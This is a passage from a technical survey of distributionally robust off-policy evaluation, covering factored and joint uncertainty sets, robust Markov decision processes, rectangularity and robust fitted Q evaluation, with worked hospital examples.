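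Some of the improvement may come from how the policies were scored. The experiment assigned "Nothing" five times as often as any one letter, so the score of a policy that sends nothing is much less noisy. In a city of average size, with about 1,780 voters, the standard error is roughly 0.015 for sending nothing to everyone and 0.034 for sending everyone the strongest letter. Noisier scores have lower 5th percentiles even if the true rewards are the same. The pattern in the table is consistent with robustness helping, but a shift towards "Nothing" would produce some of it even if it didn't.

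The experiment compares learned policies with one another, so it is only indirect evidence about evaluation. It suggests that optimising against a KL ball protects against some of the differences between real cities, but it does not test whether the estimated worst case is a valid bound. To test that, one would fix a policy, compute its worst-case cost from 100 cities at a given radius, and count how often its cost in the held-out city was higher. The scores would need to allow for noise, since a policy could exceed the bound by chance in a small city.

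## Limiting the worst case to what can actually change

A joint KL ball lets the mix of patients and the outcomes of treatment change together, up to one shared radius. Often somebody knows more than that. Suppose a hospital expects older patients but has no reason to think its treatments will work differently. In the young/old population, raising the share of old patients from 20% to 60% took the harm rate from 5% to 9%. The divergence of the new mix from the old one is

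$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.38 \text{ nats}.$$

A ball with this radius around the distribution of contexts alone gives a worst case of 9%, because populations with a larger share of old patients fall outside it. A ball with the same radius around the joint distribution of contexts and outcomes gives a worst case of about 33%. The policy therefore meets a limit of 10% only with the first ball, although both are just large enough to include the population the hospital expects.

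As with the joint ball of radius 0.021, most of the increase comes from outcome shift. The share of old patients rises only to 29%, while the harm rate rises from 3% to 22% among the young and from 13% to 58% among the old. The change in the age mix accounts for 0.025 of the 0.38 nats.

*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) makes the same objection under the opposite assumption, that the contexts stay the same and only the outcomes change. It says that considering distributions this assumption rules out wastes part of the radius. In the young/old example, though, excluding them makes little difference. At the radius where the joint ball reaches 10%, a set that fixes the age mix and allows the same divergence within each age group gives 9.7%. Nearly all of the improvement from 33% to 9% therefore comes from ruling out outcome shift, and the logs cannot show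 whether that is justified.

### Separate radii for contexts and outcomes

Mu, Chandak and colleagues (2022), in *Factored DRO*, allow both kinds of shift but give each its own radius (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation). In terms of cost, the worst case is

$$V_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \sup_{P_X}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, m(x,a)\Big], \qquad m(x,a) = \sup_{P_{C\mid x,a}} \mathbb{E}[C].$$

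The outer supremum covers context distributions within a KL radius $\delta_X$ of the logged one. The inner supremum covers outcome distributions within a radius $\delta_C$, separately for each context and action. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each combination of context and action, apply the KL dual to the logged costs in that cell. This gives $m(x,a)$.
2. In each context, average $m(x,a)$ over the actions that the target policy would choose.
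3. Apply the KL dual again, this time to those averages over the logged contexts.

The first step does not involve the target policy, so one can reuse its results for every candidate policy. It also uses no importance weights, because each cell contains only one action.

With $\delta_X = 0.38$, the worst case in the young/old example is 9% if outcomes cannot change, 10.2% if $\delta_C = 0.001$ and 13.1% if $\delta_C = 0.01$. It reaches the policy's cost limit at an outcome radius of only about 0.0007. All three bounds are still far below 33%. A factored bound never exceeds the bound from a joint ball of radius $\delta_X + \delta_C$, because that ball contains every environment in the factored set.

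In the first step of the estimator, Mu and colleagues divide by the expected number of rows in a cell. The divisor needs to be the actual number, because using the expected number brings back the problem with unnormalised weights. If a cell has 5% fewer rows than expected, its radius falls by about 0.05, which makes a radius of 0.001 negative.

Mu and colleagues prove that the error in the worst-case cost shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{\log(n)/n}$ if there are finitely many contexts and the logs cover every cell. But the constant multiplying this rate is proportional to $1/\delta_C^2$, which is a million for the value $\delta_C = 0.001$ that they use in their main experiments, and it also grows as the rarest cell gets rarer. Shen and colleagues think that the factor of $\log(n)$ comes from the method of proof and that a different analysis would remove it.

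With continuous contexts, most cells contain at most one row. The practical version of the algorithm therefore uses regression to predict the first five powers of the cost from context and action, and combines them in a Taylor series for the average exponential. With costs, an unrestricted search over $\alpha$ would return a worst-case cost of zero, because the truncated series grows only like a power of $1/\alpha$ and the dual expression therefore falls to zero as $\alpha$ shrinks. Excluding small values of $\alpha$ from the search is enough to prevent this at small outcome radii, where the right $\alpha$ is large and the series is accurate. None of this is necessary for a yes-or-no cost, because the shortcut through the estimated harm rate also works within each context.

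### Yes-or-no costs and the joint ball

If the cost is a yes-or-no event, the worst case over a joint KL ball depends only on the radius and the logged harm rate. Two policies with the same logged rate therefore get the same bound, even if their harm is distributed differently across patients. Suppose one policy harms 5% of patients in each age group, and another harms 3% of the young and 13% of the old. At a radius of 0.38, the worst-case harm rate over the joint ball is 33% for both policies. Over a ball on contexts alone, it is 5% for the first and 9% for the second.

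This matters even more when learning a policy. The worst-case rate rises with the logged rate, so the policy with the lowest logged rate also has the lowest worst-case rate, whatever the radius. Robust learning therefore returns the same policy as ordinary learning. Hu and colleagues proved a similar result for classifiers in 2018, and Mu and colleagues observed the problem in their experiments with binary rewards.

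Their simulation shows how separate radii help. One action fails 50% of the time for the groups that make up 80% of the training population and 80% of the time for the disadvantaged groups that make up the rest, for an average of 56%. Another action fails 65% of the time for everybody. Between these two, minimizing the worst case over a joint ball selects the first at every radius. Minimizing it over a ball on contexts selects the second once the radius exceeds 0.22 nats, because the disadvantaged groups can then make up more than half of the population.

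Mu and colleagues trained policies on 20,000 simulated rows and tested them on populations increasingly different from the training population. They fixed the factored method's context radius in advance, while the joint method could use whichever radius worked best for each test population. The factored policy still did better than the joint policy once the test population differed substantially from the training population. When the two populations hardly differed, the factored policy did slightly worse than a policy trained without robustness.

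The same advantage appeared in two tests based on real data. One used 2,407 labelled images, in which one group made up 30% of the training data and 85% of the test data. The other used the Michigan voting records, training on one city and testing on some very different ones. The joint method also learned good policies when the rewards were continuous, as expected if yes-or-no costs cause the problem. All of these experiments evaluate learned policies, so they do not show how often the factored worst case is a valid bound.

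### The two-layer Wasserstein bound

Shen and colleagues keep the same two layers but measure both shifts with Wasserstein distance. The inner layer moves logged outcomes to nearby outcomes with higher costs, and the outer layer moves logged contexts to nearby contexts where the policy does worse.

In the young/old example, suppose the ages are 40 and 70 and the distance between harm and no harm is 1. The shift to 60% old moves 40% of patients by 30 years, an average of 12 years, so a context radius of 12 years gives a bound of 9% on the harm rate. An outcome radius of 0.01 adds one percentage point to the harm rate in each group, which raises the bound to exactly 10%. The effects of these radii are easier to explain to a doctor than the effect of an outcome radius of 0.0007 nats.

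The stroke trial tested this two-layer method. The KL method it was compared with, the factored method of Mu and colleagues, also separates the layers, so the experiment compares distances and doesn't measure the benefit of the separation. Only the contexts had shifted in that test, but the method also allowed for a shift in outcomes, which probably explains part of the gap between the test cost of 0.38 and the smallest smoothed Wasserstein bound of 0.59.

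The linear program, which used only the contexts seen in training, lowered the bounds to 0.53, 0.61 and 0.79 at radii of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. Choosing the policy to minimise the smoothed worst case helped about as much, lowering the bound from 0.59 to 0.54 at the smallest radius. The policy chosen there treated all fully conscious patients and 80% of the others.

The theory behind the method does not reach the stroke data. The estimation error shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, without the factor of $\log(n)$ and without getting worse at small radii. But the theorem requires

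$$n \ge \frac{2\log\big(4\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|/\delta\big)}{(\mu_\pi\,\mu_x)^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of contexts and actions, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, $\mu_\pi$ is the smallest probability of any logged action and $\mu_x$ is that of the rarest context. With 9,936 contexts and two equally likely treatments, 95% confidence would take at least 11 billion patients. The trial had 19,435.

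*Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* improves on this by allowing any bounded measure of distance, so two changes in a patient's condition can count differently even if they are equally large in squared units. It also proves a tighter error bound for the inner step. With two age groups, two treatments, a yes-or-no cost and 1,000 logged patients in a cell, the margin for that cell at 95% confidence is 9 percentage points, compared with 21 under the analysis of Shen and colleagues. But 9 points is still more than the whole margin in the running example.

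### Robust regression where the logs are thin

When only the population changes, the outcome model can still be wrong about contexts that are rare in the logs. Guo and colleagues apply the worst case to this uncertainty. Their method needs a sample of the deployment contexts, or at least the density ratio, so it cannot replace an uncertainty set when the new population is unknown. It also produces an estimate rather than a bound.

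They derive the regression from a game between two players. One chooses a predicted distribution of costs, $f(c \mid x,a)$, and the other chooses the true one, $g(c \mid x,a)$, to make the prediction look as bad as possible:

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\text{deployment},\ c\sim g}\left[\log\frac{f_0(c)}{f(c\mid x,a)}\right].$$

Here $f_0$ is a base prediction fixed in advance. The second player must choose a $g$ that reproduces the average squared cost in the logs and the average product of cost with each feature. These constraints apply to the logs, but the loss is an average over the deployment population. The second player therefore has little freedom where logged data is plentiful but can choose any values where there is none, and there the first player's safest reply is the base prediction.

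If the base prediction is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the solution is also normal, with mean

$$\mu(x,a) = \frac{\theta\, W\, h(x,a) + \mu_0/\sigma_0^2}{\theta\, W + 1/\sigma_0^2}, \qquad W = \frac{P_{\text{logs}}(x,a)}{P_{\text{deployment}}(x,a)},$$

where $h$ is a linear function fitted to the data and $\theta$ is a fitted constant. Suppose the new hospital has the older population, but 2% of its patients are children, whom the logs never included. For them $W = 0$, so the predicted harm rate is the base value. If the rest of the model is right, a base value of 5% gives an overall estimate of 8.9%, which passes. A base value of 100% gives 10.8%, which fails. The data cannot settle which base value is right.

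Guo and colleagues also bound the bias. Let $s$ be the share of deployment cases that the logs cover, $R$ the largest ratio of deployment to logged probability among them, and $H$ an upper limit on the base prediction's mean squared error. With high probability, the bias is at most

$$\sqrt{\,s R\,\big(\bar\sigma^2 + \text{terms for optimisation and sampling error}\big) + (1-s)\,H\,},$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average predicted variance in the logs. As coverage disappears, the bound approaches $\sqrt{H}$, whereas the error of an ordinary regression can be arbitrarily large. That is a real advantage under extreme shifts. As a number to put in a certificate, however, the bound is useless, because $\bar\sigma^2$ includes the randomness of individual outcomes, which does not shrink with more data. In the young/old example, with full coverage, $\bar\sigma^2$ is about 0.046 and $R$ is 3, so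 the bound on the bias cannot fall below 37 percentage points.

The experiments are more favourable. Guo and colleagues turned nine classification data sets, with between 214 and 20,000 cases, into logged decisions and combined them with different logging policies, target policies and population shifts. Where only the policy changed, their estimators were the most accurate in over 90% of 360 conditions. In the 1,260 conditions that included population shifts, they report 72%, an average of 78% when the density ratio was known and 68% when it had to be estimated.

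With an estimated ratio, correcting the regression for the policy change alone worked best in 690 conditions, while also correcting for the population worked best in only 161, apparently because errors in the estimated ratio outweighed the benefit of using it. For each condition, the best of three estimators from each family was also chosen by comparison with the true value, which nobody could do in practice.

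### Asking people which variables may shift

Even a ball on contexts alone lets every recorded feature change. In *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022) looked at how many features differ between data sets. In a set of business loans, 4 of 28 features changed between the years before and after 2006. In American census data, only a few pairs of states differed in every feature. They therefore propose that an expert name the variables $Z$ that may shift, while everything else keeps its logged distribution given $Z$.

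They limit the size of the shift by a density ratio of at most $\Lambda$, without a lower limit. The worst case is then a CVaR of group averages:

$$\min_b\Big\{b + \Lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\big[(\bar c(Z) - b)_+\big]\Big\}, \qquad \bar c(Z) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}[w\,C \mid Z],$$

where $w$ is the usual importance weight. The set can make old patients more common but cannot single out those who come to harm. If $Z$ is continuous, few patients share a value, and the estimator needs an assumption about how quickly the average cost can change with $Z$. Singh and colleagues set this limit to 1 in one experiment and 0.01 in another.

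An earlier paper by the same four researchers gives a causal reason for such a set. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, start from a causal graph in which an expert marks the variables whose distribution may differ between environments. Causal methods usually protect against any change in the marked variables, however large. Singh and colleagues limit the size of the change as well. In the young/old example, with $\Lambda = 3$, the combination is much tighter than either restriction alone:

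| What may change | Worst-case harm rate |
|---|---|
| Anything, by a factor of at most 3 | 15% |
| Only the age mix, by any amount | 13% |
| Only the age mix, by a factor of at most 3 | 9% |

Their calculation requires that the graph include all common causes and that nothing else in the graph cause the marked variables. Age meets the second condition, but blood pressure doesn't because age affects it.

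Both papers report the same tests on policies that make sequences of decisions. One is a walk along a cliff edge on a grid, and the other is a simulator of sepsis treatment in which only the patients' glucose levels may behave differently. The sepsis costs run from −1 for discharge to 1 for death. With the signs flipped to costs, the results were:

| Test | No shift | All variables may shift | Only named variables may shift |
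|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, Λ = 1.25 | 1,136 | 1,222 | 1,191 |
| Cliff, Λ = 2.5 | 1,136 | 1,448 | 1,416 |
| Sepsis, Λ = 1.25 | 0.037 | 0.939 | 0.662 |

Naming the variables removed 37% of the increase in the first row, 10% in the second and 31% in the third. The sepsis bound is still very pessimistic for such a small shift, partly because the worst case can recur at every step.

For single decisions, they tested a policy for dosing the blood thinner warfarin on data from 5,528 patients, with the mix of recorded races as the named variable. The reward was 1 for a correct dose and 0 otherwise. The mean squared error was about 0.1 with no allowance for shift and about 0.7 when everything could shift. An error of 0.7 corresponds to a typical error of 84 percentage points, so that bound was nearly vacuous. The bound from the restricted set was much closer to the true value.

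### When somebody names the wrong variable

The tighter bound holds only if the expert is right. Suppose the expert names sex instead of age, sex is unrelated to age, and 5% of men and 5% of women come to harm. The computed worst case is then 5% at any radius. If the share of old patients rises to 80%, the true rate is 11%, but the computed worst case stays at 5%. Singh and colleagues caution in the 2022 paper against relying on such results without scrutinising the causal assumptions. In their simulated single-decision test, where the named variable was the right one, the restricted set was the most accurate for moderate shifts, but the joint set did better for large ones.

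If $\Lambda$ stays the same, adding a variable to the list never shrinks the set. One can therefore add the doubtful variables one at a time and see which would make the policy fail.

Data from another period or place can also help identify what may change. In *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) compare such data with the logs. For each variable in a causal graph, they test whether its distribution given its direct causes is the same in both data sets. If it is, they keep the logged distribution. For the remaining variables, including the outcome if necessary, they fit equations to subsets of the data, such as different cities, and let each coefficient vary between its smallest and largest fitted values. The worst case is the highest cost over all combinations of these coefficients. They report more accurate evaluations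 than with distance-based sets, especially when the mechanisms could vary widely. The method requires knowing the direct causes of each uncertain variable, which they describe as their strongest assumption.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a variable is stable. If the harm rate among the young rises from 3% to 4%, a comparison of 500 young patients from each hospital will miss the change about six times in seven. Yet a rise of that size at every age would use up the older population's whole margin. Avery and colleagues suggest correcting for multiple tests, which makes false alarms rarer but real changes easier to miss. The analysis then holds more variables fixed, which lowers the bound without any new evidence that the policy is safe.

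## Worst-case transitions in sequential decisions

A patient who gets worse on Monday needs different treatment on Tuesday, and Tuesday's treatment affects the patient's condition on Wednesday. The usual model for decisions like these is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the process is in a state $s$ and the policy selects an action $a$, at an expected cost of $c(s,a)$. The process then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones.

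A *robust* MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a collection of possible sets, called an uncertainty set. The worst case can be modeled as an adversary who knows the policy and picks the probabilities that maximize its total cost. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. It became practical in 2005, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui assumed that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Uncertainty sets that satisfy this assumption are called *rectangular*.

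Suppose every patient arrives at a hospital stable. Under the target policy, a stable patient has a 5% chance of being critical the next day, and a critical patient has an 80% chance of still being critical. Harmful events happen on 2% of stable days and 32% of critical days. Each day a patient has a 20% chance of leaving, so the average stay is five days and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.8. Patients spend 10% of their days in critical condition. Harmful events therefore happen on 5% of all days, or 25 times per 100 stays. The cost limit is 10% of days, or 50 events per 100 stays.

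### The robust Bellman operator

Let $v(s)$ be a guess at the worst-case total cost from state $s$ onwards. The *robust Bellman operator* for a fixed policy improves the guess by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \sup_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ contains the next-state distributions that the adversary may choose after action $a$ in state $s$. The supremum has the same form as in a single decision, with the future cost $v(s')$ in place of the immediate cost, so the dual formulas for single decisions still apply. Huang and colleagues give the resulting equations for Wasserstein, total variation, KL and chi-square sets. For a density-ratio bound $\Lambda$, Bennett and colleagues apply the usual mix of average and CVaR to $v(s')$. Both terms are taken over the logged transitions, so the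 logs are enough to estimate them.

Applying the operator repeatedly converges to a unique fixed point $v^*$ from any starting guess. To see why, take two guesses that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. Their averages under any next-state distribution differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so their highest averages do too. Discounting reduces the difference to at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. The operator is therefore a *contraction*, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

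This argument doesn't use rectangularity. Grand-Clément explains that rectangularity makes $v^*$ the true worst case. The operator selects the worst next-state distribution separately in each state. If the set is rectangular, these distributions together form an environment in the set, where the policy's cost is exactly $v^*$. If the set is not rectangular, it may contain no environment that combines them. The policy's cost is still at most $v^*$ in every environment in the set, but it may be lower than $v^*$ in all of them.

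Discounting is unnecessary when the number of steps is fixed. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) uses a version that makes a single backward pass from the last step.

### Two states by hand

Let $\Lambda = 2$ for the hospital's transitions. The chance that a stable patient becomes critical can double, from 5% to 10%. The chance that a critical patient stays critical cannot double from 80%, but the chance of recovery can halve from 20% to 10%, which leaves 90% critical. Being critical never costs less than being stable, so these values are the worst case in every round. In events per 100 stays, one round of the calculation is

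$$v(\text{stable}) \leftarrow 2 + 0.8\,\big[0.9\,v(\text{stable}) + 0.1\,v(\text{critical})\big],$$
$$v(\text{critical}) \leftarrow 32 + 0.8\,\big[0.1\,v(\text{stable}) + 0.9\,v(\text{critical})\big].$$

Starting from zero, the first round gives 2 and 32. The second gives 2 + 0.8 × (1.8 + 3.2) = 6 for a stable patient and 32 + 0.8 × (0.2 + 28.8) = 55.2 for a critical one. One can also start from 160 in both states, which is the cost if every day of every stay were as dangerous as a critical day. For a patient who arrives stable, the two calculations go as follows:

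| Rounds | Starting from 0 | Starting from 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 130.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 108.4 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 92.7 |
| 10 | 34.7 | 51.9 |
| 20 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| Fixed point | 43.3 | 43.3 |

The worst case is 43.3 events per 100 stays, or 8.7% per day, so the policy passes. In the worst-case environment, patients spend 22% of their days in critical condition.

Stopping early is safe for a certificate if the values start from 160, because they are then too high in every round. Values that start from zero are too low in every round, so stopping early could pass a policy that should fail.

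An auditor can verify a bound even more quickly, without repeating the whole calculation. Grand-Clément proves a lemma which, restated for costs, implies that any guess $v$ is an upper bound on the worst case if $\mathcal{T}v$ is no higher than $v$ in any state. Suppose someone proposes 44 for stable patients and 128 for critical ones. Applying $\mathcal{T}$ once gives 43.92 and 127.68. Both values are lower, so the worst case is at most 44 events per 100 stays.

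### What rectangularity assumes about the world

Suppose every trip uses two road segments. In dry weather, the accident rate is 1% on the first segment and 2% on the second. In wet weather, it is 2% on the first and 1% on the second, perhaps because drivers slow down there. Either way, the expected number of accidents is 3 per 100 trips. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose the weather separately for each segment, so the worst case is wet on the first and dry on the second, with 4 accidents per 100 trips. The policy would therefore fail certification against a limit of 3.5, although its true rate never exceeds 3.

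Four accidents per 100 trips is the right answer if the weather can change between the segments, for example if people drive the first segment on wet mornings and the second on dry evenings. Grand-Clément proves a general version of this for any uncertainty set, where the adversary chooses again at every step after seeing the current state and action. If a policy always treats the same state in the same way, its worst case against this adversary is exactly its worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original set, called the *rectangular extension*. A rectangular certificate therefore also covers conditions that vary from day to day.

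The assumption loosens the bound only when conditions that are bad in one state are good in another. If a shortage of nurses instead doubles the risk of becoming critical and also halves the chance of recovery, the hospital's worst case of 43.3 could occur in a real environment, so the bound is not loose.

A weaker version, *s-rectangularity*, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but links its choices for the actions within a state. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) credits it to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). Suppose a driver at a junction picks one of the two roads at random. With s-rectangularity, the weather must be the same on both roads, and the worst-case average accident rate is 1.5%. If the adversary can choose the weather separately for each road, the rate is 2%. For a policy that never randomises, the two versions give the same bound, because the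 policy takes only one action in each state.

### Hidden factors that last

The rectangular set was too large in the road example, but it can also be too small if an unrecorded factor stays with a patient from one step to the next. Bennett and colleagues assume that hidden factors are drawn afresh at every step, which leads to a rectangular set. They cite a 2020 paper by Namkoong and colleagues, which showed that without this assumption, a hidden factor can change a policy's value by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

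Suppose that patients have a fever on half of all nights, and that ten fevers in a row cause lasting harm. If each night is independent of the others, the chance of harm over ten nights is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that half of the patients have an unrecorded infection and a fever every night, while the other half never have a fever. Fevers still occur on half of all nights, but the chance of harm is now 50%. Each additional night of fever needed to cause harm would double the ratio between these two probabilities.

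A density-ratio bound of $\Lambda = 2$ on the nightly rate would not cover the infection. Under that bound, the chance of fever can rise to at most 75%, which puts the chance of harm at 5.6%. The set has to be wide enough to include each patient's own probabilities, and it is hard to tell from nightly averages how much patients differ.

### Why coupled sets are hard

If rectangular sets are too pessimistic, one can instead describe the links between states and compute the worst case over the resulting *coupled* set. This is easy when one variable, such as the weather, drives all the transitions, because one can evaluate the policy at many values of that variable. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that the problem is intractable in general. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) restates their theorem in a form that matches the certification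 problem. Deciding whether the worst-case cost of a fixed policy exceeds a given limit is strongly NP-hard, even if linear inequalities describe the set. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the worst case in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of digits of accuracy.

Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, that turns the problem into a famous puzzle about routes. There are $n$ towns connected by one-way roads. The cost per day is 0 at home and 1 in any other town. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road. These choices are coupled across towns because the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out of it.

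Under this restriction, the average time to return home is at most $n$ days. Because of discounting, the cost reaches its highest conceivable value only if every return takes exactly $n$ days, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. Computing the worst-case cost would therefore show whether such a trip exists, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

The exact worst case is computationally hard to find. The rectangular extension still gives a valid upper bound, but in general there is no quick way to tell how loose it is.

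### Between rectangular and fully coupled

Researchers have looked for sets that allow some coupling but are still manageable. *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) uses a small number of shared factors. Each factor is a distribution over next states, and every transition is a blend of the factors in fixed, known proportions. A factor might be a disease that several groups of patients have to different degrees. The adversary can change the factors but not the proportions, so a change in one disease affects all the groups.

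This looks like a good compromise, but it makes no difference to the evaluation of a fixed policy if costs depend only on the current state and action. Grand-Clément shows that the worst case is then the same as for the rectangular extension. The reason is that the worst version of a factor sends patients to the most expensive states, and that version is the worst for every group. Factors of this kind cannot represent the two roads, where the same weather helps on one and hurts on the other. If costs also depend on the next state, the factor model can be tighter, but evaluation becomes NP-hard even with a single factor. (ChatGPT found the proof of that result.)

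A limit on the total change gives tighter bounds. Suppose the coupled set allows the probability of being critical the next day to rise by at most 0.1 in total across the hospital's two states. In the worst case, the whole increase falls on stable patients, whose risk rises from 5% to 15%, and there are 47.5 events per 100 stays. The rectangular extension allows an increase of 0.1 in each state, which raises the worst case to 55. The policy therefore meets the cost limit under the coupled set but not under the rectangular extension.

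One way to compute such a worst case is to divide the total between the states, solve the rectangular problem for that division, and repeat for every possible division. This is easy with two states but impractical with hundreds. In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study sets of this type where an $L_p$ norm limits the change. They show that such a set breaks down into infinitely many rectangular ones, and they derive a dual formula that avoids searching through them all. They report that the resulting algorithms did much better than brute force, and describe them as the first for evaluating a policy over non-rectangular sets. However, at least the 2018 paper already had an evaluation algorithm for its factor sets.

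Another option is to limit how often the transitions may differ from the logged ones. Grand-Clément describes a model called "lightning does not strike twice", in which they may differ at most $k$ times in any one sequence. This restores the step-by-step calculation if the state also records how many deviations are left. For the hospital, one starts from the ordinary costs of 25 for a stable patient and 100 for a critical one. If one bad day is still possible, the adversary does best to use it immediately, and a stable patient's cost is

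$$2 + 0.8 \times (0.9 \times 25 + 0.1 \times 100) = 28.$$

The worst case is 30.6 if two days per stay can be bad, 32.9 if three can, and 43.3 if every day can. A hospital that expects an occasional equipment failure, but not a permanent decline, could justify a bound based on a limited number of bad days.

The same idea works for other sets if the past can leave the adversary with only a few different sets of remaining choices. A set is *k-rectangular* if there are at most $k$ of these, whatever has happened so far. An ordinary rectangular set has $k = 1$, and a budget of three bad days has $k = 4$. The state has to record only which set of choices remains.

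### Transitions, visited states or whole stays

An uncertainty set doesn't have to limit the transitions at all. The policy's average cost per step can also be written as

$$\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, c(s,a), \qquad d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s),$$

where $d$ is the *visitation distribution*, the discounted share of time spent in each state. In the hospital it is 90% stable and 10% critical. One can place the set directly around $d$ and treat the visited states like the contexts of a single decision. With $\Lambda = 2$, the critical share can double to 20%, which gives a harm rate of 8% per day or 40 events per 100 stays.

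A set around $d$ covers more time in critical condition for any reason, including sicker patients on arrival. But it can also contain distributions that no transitions could produce. In the example every patient arrives stable, and first days make up a fifth of all patient-days, so the critical share can never exceed 80%. In general, $d$ must satisfy the balance equation

$$d(s') = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a),$$

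where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states.

*Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) also expresses the policy's value through $d$, but its uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball around each state's logged distribution of actions and next states, not a set around $d$ itself. The change in $d$ follows from a version of the balance equation. Because the set is defined separately for each state, it is s-rectangular and belongs with the transition sets.

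Their motivating example is a medicine tested on young, healthy people and later given to the elderly. A transition set represents this shift poorly, because a patient's age is fixed on arrival and no treatment changes it. The shift belongs in $d_0$ or in a set around $d$. Their theory also assumes that the process can eventually get from any state to any other, which is false when the state includes age.

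One can also treat each stay as a single decision and limit how much more common any complete course of events may become. This suits a change in the mix of patients, including lasting traits that nobody recorded, because it gives more weight to an unusual patient's whole stay. In the example, fewer than a third of stays involve any harm, so with $\Lambda = 2$ the worst case doubles the number of events to 50 per 100 stays, which is exactly the limit.

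| What may change | Real shift it describes | Worst-case events per 100 stays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 25 |
| Transitions on one day per stay, Λ = 2 | An isolated failure | 28 |
| Visitation distribution, Λ = 2 | More days in critical condition, for any reason | 40 |
| Transitions on every day, Λ = 2 | A lasting decline in staffing or equipment | 43.3 |
| Whole stays, Λ = 2 | A different mix of patients, including unrecorded traits | 50 |

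The same $\Lambda$ allows different changes in each row. Doubling the probability of every transition can make a particular five-day course of illness up to 16 times as likely, which the set of whole stays would not allow. The set of whole stays still gives the highest bound because it also lets harm become more common among patients in the same condition, while the other sets keep the rates of harm at 2% and 32%.

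## Robust fitted Q evaluation

The two-state calculation used known transition probabilities. In practice we have only a log, where each row records a state, an action, a cost and a next state. If the state includes blood pressure, age and test results, almost no two rows start from the same state, so the log usually contains only one next state for each starting state.

Ordinary fitted Q evaluation needs only one next state per row because it estimates average future cost. Each next state gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of that average, and the regression smooths out the noise across similar rows. The worst case depends on the whole distribution of next states. Under a density-ratio bound, it is found by making some logged next states more common and others less common, which is impossible with only one. Applying the robust Bellman operator row by row would therefore return the hospital's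 ordinary cost of 25 events per 100 stays instead of the worst case of 43.3. Repeated visits reduce this error only slowly. With two next states per visit and $\Lambda = 2$, the estimated worst-case chance that a stable patient becomes critical averages 7.4%, but the correct value is 10%.

### A target whose average is the worst case

Bennett and colleagues get around this by changing what the regression predicts. They compute an artificial target for each row, called a *pseudo-outcome*, whose average over next states is the worst case. Let $v(s')$ be the current guess at the future cost from state $s'$ under the target policy. Let $\beta(s,a)$ be the threshold that $v(s')$ exceeds with probability $1/(1+\Lambda)$ in the logged environment. For costs, the pseudo-outcome is

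$$y = c + \gamma\Big[\tfrac{1}{\Lambda}\,v(s') + \big(1-\tfrac{1}{\Lambda}\big)\Big(\beta + (1+\Lambda)\big(v(s')-\beta\big)_+\Big)\Big].$$

The first term in the square brackets averages to the mean and the second to the CVaR, in the proportions that the density-ratio formula requires. Collecting terms gives a simpler form:

$$y = c + \gamma\,\big[\beta + k\,(v(s')-\beta)\big], \qquad k = \begin{cases}\Lambda & \text{if } v(s') \ge \beta,\\ 1/\Lambda & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

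A next state above the threshold has its distance from the threshold multiplied by $\Lambda$, and one below it has its distance divided by $\Lambda$. The algorithm, RobustFQE, works as follows:

1. Split the log into $M$ batches, one per round, and choose a starting guess for $v$.
2. On the first half of the batch, estimate $\beta(s,a)$ by quantile regression. This is a regression that penalises predictions that are too low $\Lambda$ times as heavily as predictions that are too high.
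3. On the second half, compute $y$ for every row.
4. Fit $q(s,a)$ to predict $y$ by least squares.
5. Average $q$ over the target policy's actions to get the new $v$, and go to the next batch.

After the last round, the average of $v$ over starting states is the estimated worst-case cost. Using fresh rows for each step keeps the errors of the different regressions independent, but it uses up data quickly. With 100,000 rows and 20 rounds of two regressions each, every regression gets 2,500 rows.

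Bennett and colleagues start from $v = 0$, which is conservative when rewards are never negative. For costs, the conservative starting value is again the highest possible total cost.

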